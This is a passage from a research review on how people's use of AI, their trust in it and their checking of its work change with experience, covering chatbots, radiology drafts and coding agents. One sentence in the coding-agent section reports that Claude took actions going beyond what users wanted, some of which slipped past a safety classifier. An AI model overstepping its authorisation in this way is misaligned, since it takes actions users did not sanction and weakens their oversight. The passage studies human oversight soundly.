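Most use was much shallower, with students typically asking for a fact or a piece of text and finishing in one or two turns. Only 7 of the 36 showed what Ammari and colleagues call trust calibration, such as asking ChatGPT whether it was sure or checking its answer elsewhere. Even students who corrected an answer rarely questioned how reliable ChatGPT was in general. One student looking for recent novels received a made-up title with a detailed synopsis. When ChatGPT could only suggest looking for it in bookshops and libraries, she asked one unrelated question and left. She may have concluded that ChatGPT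 was unreliable about books or lost interest, but a log can't show which.

Ammari and colleagues argue that repair literacy develops through use. Their examples show students repairing conversations, but they don't show the same students getting better at it over months. The students had also volunteered as active ChatGPT users, so the study left out anyone who had given up on it.

The ability to repair a failed conversation may also affect who keeps using AI. In a companion analysis, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of a student returning the following week. They attribute this to the satisfaction of fixing a breakdown. Heavy users may simply have received more apologies, but if that explanation is right, people who can repair a failed conversation are more likely to become long-term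 users. A gap like Anthropic's would then arise partly because users learn and partly because less skilled users leave.

### Seven batches of chest X-rays

In radiology the task repeats almost exactly, so changes in performance are easier to measure. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, had five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. An AI drafted a report for each X-ray, which the radiologist could approve or revise. The average time per X-ray fell by about 25%, from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end. The share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

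Revising fewer drafts cannot fully explain why the radiologists got faster. The share they revised fell from 45.4% to 39.8%. Even if approving a draft had taken no time, so that each revision averaged about 57 seconds at the start, that drop would have cut the overall average only to 22.6 seconds. So they must also have spent less time on drafts of the same kind, unless the later X-rays were easier. Normal X-rays were easier for the AI, since radiologists approved 68.9% of its drafts for them and 52.6% for abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. But the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 percentage points between the first batch and the last to explain the whole rise in approvals.

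Practice at the task itself can save a lot of time. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, trainees' reading times fell most steeply over their first 50 scans, and by the 200th scan radiology trainees were 174 seconds faster per scan. Qualified radiologists have much less to learn about chest X-rays, so such practice probably explains little of the improvement in Hong's study. But they may have been less familiar with reviewing AI drafts and with the software they used. Learning the software would make them faster with any AI.

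Hong's radiologists may also have learned where the AI tends to go wrong. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning this about their own systems, rechecking those findings and moving faster through the others. Or Hong's radiologists may just have grown more comfortable with the AI's drafts, which can save time by itself. In an earlier study, one reader who remained sceptical of AI drafts took longer with them than without, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

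Average times and approval rates cannot separate these explanations. If readers also interpreted some X-rays without drafts in every batch, their times on those would show how much they had gained from practice at reading X-rays. Switching to a different AI with the same interface would then show how much of the remaining gain depended on familiarity with the first one. Accuracy matters too, because a reader who has learned the AI's weaknesses should approve more of its good drafts and fewer of its bad ones. Hong and colleagues caution that the greater willingness to approve drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

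### Does training speed this up?

Teaching people to use AI might help if they learn little from ordinary use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to study construction engineering from lecture slides, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured framework for prompting it. The students then took a test without the AI. Students with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides, enough to lift an average student to about the 80th percentile. Students who used the AI without guidance scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than those with slides.

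Guidance therefore made a large difference to what these students got out of the AI. But the trial tested their knowledge of construction engineering, and does not show whether they would have kept prompting well without the framework.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) also ran a randomised experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The model improved average performance, but some people gained far more than others. Participants' skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who would gain, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving participants maps of the subject's main concepts reduced the spread in results.

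Anand recommends that firms give staff short training in these skills. The experiment makes this reasonable but did not test it, because participants got maps to help with the task, not training in using AI. A direct test would train a randomly chosen group of new users and follow all the new users for months to see whether the untrained ones caught up. If habits form as early as Zhu and colleagues found, training would probably work best in the first few sessions or just after a change of model.

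## How does trust in an AI form, break and recover?

The radiologists in Hong's study may have approved more of the AI's drafts over time because they came to trust it more. Researchers studied how people come to trust machines long before chatbots existed, and much of the work on trust in AI still builds on two of their accounts.

### What people base their trust on

Lee and See's 2004 review describes three bases for trust in a machine. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how the machine works and whether that suits the task. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. The insurance analyst might trust her chatbot because its last thirty summaries were accurate, because she has noticed that it works through each claim file in order, or because her firm bought a version made for insurers.

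People who use a machine learn mainly how well it performs, though they may also work out something of how it operates. Lee and See regard trust based only on a good record as more fragile than trust also based on knowing what the machine is for. In their account, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, people who stop using a machine learn nothing more about it. Continued use should therefore bring trust closer to the machine's real reliability, while early distrust can last indefinitely among people who stop.

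*Trust in Automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) divides trust by its source. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which reflects influences such as personality and culture and changes little. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as how risky the task is and how confident the person feels about doing it herself. *Learned trust* comes from what she had heard about the system before using it and what she has seen of it since.

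On this account, experience mainly changes learned trust. The analyst's learned trust may grow with every routine claim, yet she may still trust the chatbot much less on a claim that is heading for court. She has learned nothing new about the chatbot, but a mistake would now have more serious consequences.

### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes forgive a person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this *algorithm aversion*. Participants in their experiments made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could tie their bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

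One explanation is that people expect algorithms to be flawless but accept that humans make mistakes, according to the research summary in Delegation Risk Framework's *Human Trust Calibration*. If so, people's trust in an AI should fall during their first weeks of using it, even when it is better than the alternative, because that is when they will first see it make mistakes.

Later experiments limited the claim. A follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's results, since his participants turned against a model after seeing it err, while Logg's generally had no feedback on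 how accurate the advice was.

People give too little weight to advice from each other as well as from AIs, so rejecting good AI advice doesn't necessarily show an aversion to algorithms. Gor and colleagues found that expert quiz players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion and were misled by AI suggestions in 1.5% of cases. The players may have rejected correct suggestions because they distrusted the AIs or because they preferred their own answers. To tell which, researchers would have to give some players the same suggestions but say they came from a human teammate.

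Algorithm aversion is probably weaker with chatbots than in Dietvorst's first experiments. Participants in those experiments had to accept or reject a whole set of forecasts, whereas an analyst using a chatbot can correct one figure in a draft and keep the rest.

### Early and late errors

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology tested how trust develops as people receive repeated advice. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's help. The AI was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or not.

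In this experiment, participants trusted the accurate AI more. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in it rose and they did not become less likely to follow its advice. Human-like explanations made no general difference and did not make up for bad advice, but they did increase trust in the accurate AI.

The same group then varied when the AI made a mistake (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024, *The Trust Recovery Journey*). They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each time before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people become more tolerant of an occasional mistake after seeing an AI perform well for a while.

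*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view in which people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves, and are more likely to rely on the machine when their trust is the higher of the two. On this view, an error can lower trust without changing what people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst thinks she would get 70% of claims right on her own. In week 1 she expects the chatbot to get 75% right, and a mistake lowers that to 65%, so she stops relying on it. By week 20 she expects 90%, and a mistake lowers that by the same 10 points to 80%, but she keeps using the chatbot because 80% is still above her own 70%.

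The damage from an early error also depends on how much control people have over using the advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of errors no longer significantly affected reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. This fits Dietvorst's finding about adjustable forecasts. If the analyst can fix a bad draft, she has less reason to give up on the chatbot.

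The legal experiments were short, and the participants were estimating sentences for a study. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr's 2025 dissertation, describes a later experiment in the series that used a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks and changed how well the AI performed. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance changed differently over time. People did not always adjust well when an AI's performance changed, because some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a time.

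### What repairs trust

In Kahr's experiments, trust recovered when the AI gave good advice again. An AI can also try to repair trust by talking. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. Ammari's students were more likely to return to ChatGPT the following week if it had apologized, but they may have returned without trusting it again.

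Recovered trust can also be misplaced, as the dissertation points out. If the chatbot made a random slip, the analyst is right to trust it again after ten good summaries. But if it fails on every claim involving two insurers, as in the earlier example, ten good summaries of ordinary claims are no reason to trust it with the next two-insurer claim.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports the Eindhoven group's interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could point to its flaws. Inconsistency disrupted their trust, and so did the developers' frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. An update may therefore lower trust even if it makes the system more accurate, because people's trust depends partly on their ability to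 predict what the system will do.

The experts also sometimes overrode decisions they knew were correct to protect colleagues' well-being. A log would record these overrides as rejected advice, and a researcher might mistake them for distrust. In Lee and See's terms, the experts did not object to the planner's performance, but its purpose was narrower than theirs because they also cared how a plan affected the people who had to carry it out.

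These interviews cover far more experience than any of the experiments, but they rely on people's memories of how their trust developed. They may also miss anyone who disliked the system enough to leave.

### A dip in the second session

*It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) measured how trust changed among 12 usability evaluators, whose work is to watch videos of people using a product and note where they get stuck. Eight were professionals and four were graduate students who had interned in the field. Each took part in five sessions over three weeks, about six hours in total.

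In every session, participants analysed one video alone and two with AI assistants, both built on GPT-4. Kuang and colleagues had prompted one assistant to act as a novice evaluator and the other as an experienced one, but participants knew them only as versions A and B. The "experienced" assistant's suggestions were right 93% of the time and covered 76% of the problems in the videos, compared with 80% and 54% for the "novice". After each video, participants rated their trust in the assistant on a five-point scale. The software recorded whether they accepted, edited or ignored each suggestion.

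In a study by Kuang and colleagues, participants' trust in the AI assistants started high, was significantly lower in session 2 than in any other session, and recovered from session 3 onwards. Their ratings of the assistants' efficiency followed the same pattern. One participant said she was very impressed at first, became more critical after noticing mistakes, and then trusted the assistant more once she knew what to expect from it. Kuang and colleagues interpret the early enthusiasm as a novelty effect. The dip was small, with a median trust rating of 4 out of 5 in every session.

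The record of what participants did looks different.

| Session | Trust ratings | Share of suggestions ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 8.0% |
| 2 | Lower | 16.2% |
| 3 | Recovered | 13.3% |
| 4 | Recovered | 17.8% |

Ratings recovered, but participants kept ignoring roughly twice as many suggestions as in session 1. The share of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly over the five sessions. So a participant's rating of 4 probably meant something different in session 4 than in session 1, when she had barely seen the assistants fail.

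Participants also learned to tell the assistants apart. In session 1 they rated the two about equally expert, but from session 2 they rated the novice lower. A one-session study would have missed this difference. Over the whole study, participants ignored 19.7% of the novice's suggestions and 6.3% of the experienced assistant's. One evaluator eventually stopped double-checking the experienced assistant but always checked the novice.

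Some of this may have come from the evaluators learning the task. All 15 videos showed people using the same three products, so they could learn which problems kept coming up. They found more problems in session 5 than in session 3. An evaluator who recognises a problem before the AI points it out can approve a suggestion quickly without trusting the AI more than before.

### Moving towards the AI's answer

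In the usability study, people could accept a suggestion or leave it, but when the AI's advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards it. *The Confidence Equation*, by Kyootai Lee and three colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over 30 rounds spread across three sessions. In each round, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. They also received feedback on how accurate both had been.

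As participants gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, even though they made them before seeing its advice. They also relied more on the advice once they saw it, and their average accuracy improved from session to session. But they rarely adopted the AI's estimate outright. Their final estimates usually fell between the AI's and their own first estimate, closer to their own, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

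A common measure of dependence in studies of this kind is the *weight of advice*:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice, w, is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. In an invented example, a participant in session 1 first estimates 60, the AI estimates 80, and she settles on 66, so w = 6/20 = 0.3. In session 3 she first estimates 74, the AI again estimates 80, and she settles on 77, so w = 3/6 = 0.5. She gave the AI's advice more weight in session 3, even though she revised her estimate by 3 points instead of 6. If we measured only the size of her revisions, we would wrongly conclude that she had come to rely on the AI less.

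The change in first estimates is harder to interpret. Participants may have learned how the AI "thinks", as the summary suggests. But feedback would also have taught them about credit ratings, and as their estimates became more accurate, they would have moved closer to those of an accurate AI anyway. Cases where the AI repeatedly makes the same mistake could separate the two explanations. If people's first estimates drift towards the mistake, they are learning from the AI.

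When participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year, they were much more likely to follow the AI if that score was close to its recommendation. If the two conflicted, they relied on their own judgement instead.

The studies also provide evidence against a general aversion to algorithms, since participants held on to their own estimates slightly more when the advice came from a person than when it came from an AI. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants, so professional experience did not remove the anchoring.

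### Ten months of falling willingness to delegate

According to the podcast network WRKdefined, a study surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months and found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or tell it things about themselves. Their willingness fell markedly in personal contexts, especially for activities that meant something to them, but they stayed about as willing to delegate professional writing.

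This is almost certainly a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, report that its six waves ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last.

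More than half of the participants had therefore dropped out by the end. If the reported trend compares whoever answered each wave, it could partly reflect who left. It would exaggerate the decline if enthusiasts lost interest in the surveys, and understate it if people who had given up on AI were the first to stop answering. The sample also consisted mainly of AI users (Henestrosa, 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*), so it provides little evidence about people who already avoided AI.

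It is also unclear which AI people had in mind. The panel's last questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, counted Siri and Alexa as AI along with ChatGPT and Claude. Someone might have become happier to use ChatGPT at work but more wary of Alexa at home, and a question about AI in general would not separate these changes.

WRKdefined describes the decline as calibration, meaning that people were learning what AI is and isn't good for. That is possible, but confirming it would require measuring how well AI did the tasks people stopped wanting to delegate. People may also stop wanting to delegate a task without trusting the AI any less. For example, someone might write her own wedding speech, even though she expects the AI's version to be better, because she wants the words to be hers.

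People want much more AI involvement in some tasks than in others. Michel and Siegrist, in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, found that people most wanted AI involved in searching for information, forecasting the weather and programming, and least wanted it to deliver court judgments, choose job candidates or drive. They wanted more AI in tasks they saw as objective and less where errors seemed risky. If the Tübingen participants had come to see personal tasks as riskier, perhaps because of what they would have to reveal, they could have become less willing to use AI for those tasks even without any bad experience of its work.

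Trust seems to matter for delegation. WRKdefined reports that it consistently predicted willingness to delegate, but this could mean only that trusting people delegate more than wary people. To see whether a person's delegation changes with their trust, researchers compare each person's trust with their own average. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) does this for 56 people who answered questions about videos with an AI's help. When a person's trust was one unit above their average, the odds that they would choose a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as great. However, people stated their trust and intended delegation at the same point in each trial, which probably made the link look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

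### Why one curve does not fit

Trust in an AI might rise as people become familiar with it, fall as they discover its errors, or dip and then recover. Each of these patterns fits only some of the evidence.

While the Tübingen panel showed a decline, *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of AI agents that help organisers with scheduling and coordination, found that participants became more comfortable with letting the agents handle planning. Their ratings rose from about 5 out of 7 before using the agents to about 6.5 afterwards, and they attributed the change to the system's behaviour becoming more predictable and easier to understand. They were judging a single tool, built for one kind of work, whose actions they could watch, whereas the Tübingen participants were answering questions about AI across their lives.

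People can come to trust an AI more in one respect and less in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes three surveys over six months in which participants became more confident that AI could solve tasks reliably but less confident that their data was safe with it. Users can judge reliability from the answers they get, but those answers don't show them what the company does with their questions.

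That study was a small pilot with 21, 36 and 23 participants in its three waves. The share who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 66.7% to 38.9%, then rose to 69.6%, but the number of people who held that view was 14, 14 and 16. The apparent change in opinion in the second wave may have come largely from its having more participants.

Whether trust rises or falls also depends on what the person expected at the start. Under the simple update rule, trust moves towards the AI's actual success rate. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who expected 90% will come to trust it less, and someone who expected 50% will come to trust it more.

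In a group that includes both enthusiasts and sceptics, average trust can dip and then recover even though no individual's trust did. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of answers that users expect the AI to get right. The enthusiasts' expectations fall quickly, while the sceptics' rise slowly.

| Session | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
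| 2 | 70 | 52 | 61 |
| 3 | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| 4 | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average is the same in session 5 as in session 1, even though every user was wrong by 20 points in session 1 and right by session 5.

Kuang and colleagues' evaluators seem to have been a mixture of this kind. At least one described her trust as dipping and recovering. Others were sceptical in the first session and grew more trusting as they saw more correct suggestions, and one reported that his trust had risen in the better assistant and fallen in the worse one.

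## Do experienced users check the AI's work less?

One of the usability evaluators in Kuang's study stopped double-checking the better of two AI assistants but always checked the worse one. If experienced users generally behave this way, they check less because they have learned where checking is worthwhile. They might also check less because they are busy, or because nothing has gone wrong lately. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where software can record which of the AI's actions a user approved.

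Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It is an *agent*, an AI system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

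### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A beginner approves each command before it runs, so she can reject a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that at least some of them were following the work.

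But more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people supervise as closely as before. For example, a beginner might review every command in a long session, reject three and interrupt once. A year later, she might approve everything automatically and interrupt twice. Her interruptions would have doubled, but her corrections would have fallen from four to two. To compare the two ways of supervising, researchers would have to count rejections and interruptions together.

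Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help.

We also can't tell from interruptions how closely users watched the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. They may have followed some closely and answered email during others. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Probably few people watch an agent continuously for that long.

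### Settings, tasks and people who left

Automatic approval could have risen partly because people discovered the setting that turns it on. Someone who turns it on once may leave it on for hundreds of sessions, so a single decision can look like steadily growing trust. Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting pushed new users towards approving each step.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input and so more interruptions. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. The insurance analyst can't run a claims report to see whether it works, so her checking habits may change differently from a programmer's.

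People leaving could also explain the rise in automatic approval, just as it could explain the higher success rates of long-standing Claude users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so these were very heavy users. If two of ten newcomers always use automatic approval and the other eight never do, the share using it is 20%. If five of those eight then quit or use Claude Code only occasionally, the share among the remaining five is 40%, without anyone changing how they approve actions.

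All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. The company used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check the labels.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users have *approval fatigue*, meaning that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

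The approval rate alone can't confirm this. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve those 97. The increase from 93% might reflect a better model or a different mix of users. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual commands. But people often have preferences about how to do a job, so they could read both equally carefully and still reject more plans.

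Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They caught the command 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

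The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The result is still better evidence of inattention than the approval rates, because the right answer was always to refuse. But it concerns fatigue within a session rather than change over months, so a beginner at the end of a long session may check less carefully than an experienced user at the start of one.

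On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A separate AI classifier checks actions in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, but in an earlier evaluation it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

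The new default also makes the February comparison hard to repeat. Someone who started using Claude Code in September 2026 probably had automatic approval from her first session, whether or not she trusted Claude.

### Reviewers who approve more and write less

Evidence from outside Anthropic points in a similar direction. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a *pull request*, and reviewers can approve it, ask for changes or comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

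Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Everyone in the comparison contributed both early and late reviews, so the rise can't be explained by cautious reviewers dropping out. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not seem to be growing more lenient in general.

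Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving more out of habit. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to say about good code, so approvals would also rise and comments fall if the agents' work improved. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. They did find that the code changes were not getting smaller, so a drop in size doesn't explain the extra approvals.

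Some people may do less of one kind of checking and more of another. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and those who answered both times reported a moderate shift towards verification work. One developer recalled being "a lot more cautious" six months earlier, but another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

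Checking the finished code is also different from checking what an agent does while writing it. A command can delete data without leaving any sign in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. Wu and colleagues surveyed the developers only once, so they can't tell whether these developers had become less careful with experience.

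### Why rare errors are hard to keep looking for

Researchers noticed the same problem in other automated systems long before coding agents. *Automation complacency* is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. If the analyst answers email while her chatbot drafts the report, twenty weeks of experience may not make her any better at noticing its mistakes.

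When errors are rare, she also gets little reward for checking. Under the simple update rule, a long run of correct summaries makes her expect the next one to be correct too. Each check then takes as much effort as before but seems less likely to find an error.

People are more likely to miss a problem when it is rare, even when finding it is their job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening, where cancer was rare, than in the session where half the cases showed it.

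People may check an AI's work more carefully after it visibly fails, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did a series of short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code failed the supplied tests, and some passed them but had a hidden defect. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

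### When an AI improves but people check less

A more accurate AI does not reduce missed errors by much if people also check its work much less. In an invented example, an analyst's chatbot makes errors in 10% of its outputs in week 1 and 1% in week 20, while the share of outputs she checks falls from 90% to 20%. If she chooses which outputs to check at random and every check catches any error, the share of outputs with a missed error falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

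| Per 1,000 outputs | Week 1 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Outputs checked | 900 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 8 |

The chatbot now makes a tenth as many errors, but the share of outputs with missed errors falls only from 1.0% to 0.8%, because she checks 20% of outputs instead of 90%. This share is e × (1 − c), where e is the error rate and c is the share of outputs checked. If she had kept checking 90%, she would have missed errors in only 0.1% of outputs.

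She may still be right to check less. In week 1, she finds about one error for every ten outputs she checks, and by week 20 about one for every hundred. If each check takes two minutes, finding one error used to take 20 minutes and now takes more than three hours. That is too long to spend finding a misspelt street name, but it could be worthwhile if the error would send a customer the wrong payment.

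Choosing at random is also a poor way to check. If the analyst has learned where the chatbot fails, she might check the 20% of outputs that contain 80% of the errors, and would then miss errors in only 0.2% of all outputs. But a check may not catch the error. If she checks a random 20% and catches only half the errors in them, she misses errors in 0.9% of all outputs, almost as many as the 1% she would miss without checking.

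### People who check and still miss the error

In Dissanayake's experiment, participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, but they fixed the defect in only 28.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this. A better test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In 23 of the 71 attempts, participants used only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

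Most people who missed a defect did not suspect a problem. In 34 of 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents did not predict who would fix the defects, but skill in the programming language did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. So frequent use of AI may do little to help people find its errors if they don't know the work well enough themselves.

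After participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, they fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted, perhaps because of the feedback or because they had practised similar tasks.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a technology company as they used an AI agent on a data-science problem. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. The agent tended to invent this information from the same measurements it then used to make predictions, so the model would appear extremely accurate while predicting nothing useful. Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had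 this flaw, and none of the participants who built them noticed it.

People who delegated more completed more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. Two designers finished everything the task required but scored zero on understanding. Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with a good understanding of their work averaged 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deadline was also short, so stopping to understand the work left less time to finish it. Since there was only one session, the experiment can't show whether people delegate more as they gain experience.

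Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results, but their work was no better. Participants were also poor judges of how closely they would supervise the AI. Of the twelve with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Many of them were unfamiliar with the task, so they may supervise more closely in their normal jobs. Still, people may overstate how carefully they check AI when surveys ask them.

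*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the small pilot with at most 36 people per wave, found that daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7% between its first and last waves. Over the same period, participants became less confident that they could verify answers to harder problems. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 47.8% of answers were correct, and participants overestimated their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

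These results can't show that using AI caused the change, because the groups were small and changing, and there was no control group or statistical testing. The participants may have lost some of the skill needed to check answers, or they may have realised how hard checking was. The survey measured whether they thought they could prove an answer correct, not how often they tried.

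## Do productivity gains last?

Staff may speed up in the first month with a new AI tool. Finding out whether the gain lasts requires tracking them over time and comparing them with similar people who don't have the tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) did both in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company.

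The company gave some of its agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

Agents received the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. On average, 5% of a team had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. This rollout let the researchers compare agents who had just received the assistant with colleagues who were still waiting for it.

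In an invented example, an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour before she gets the assistant and 2.5 afterwards. Over the same months, a colleague without it goes from 2.0 to 2.2. The first agent improved by 0.5, but she would probably have improved by 0.2 anyway, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.3 problems an hour.

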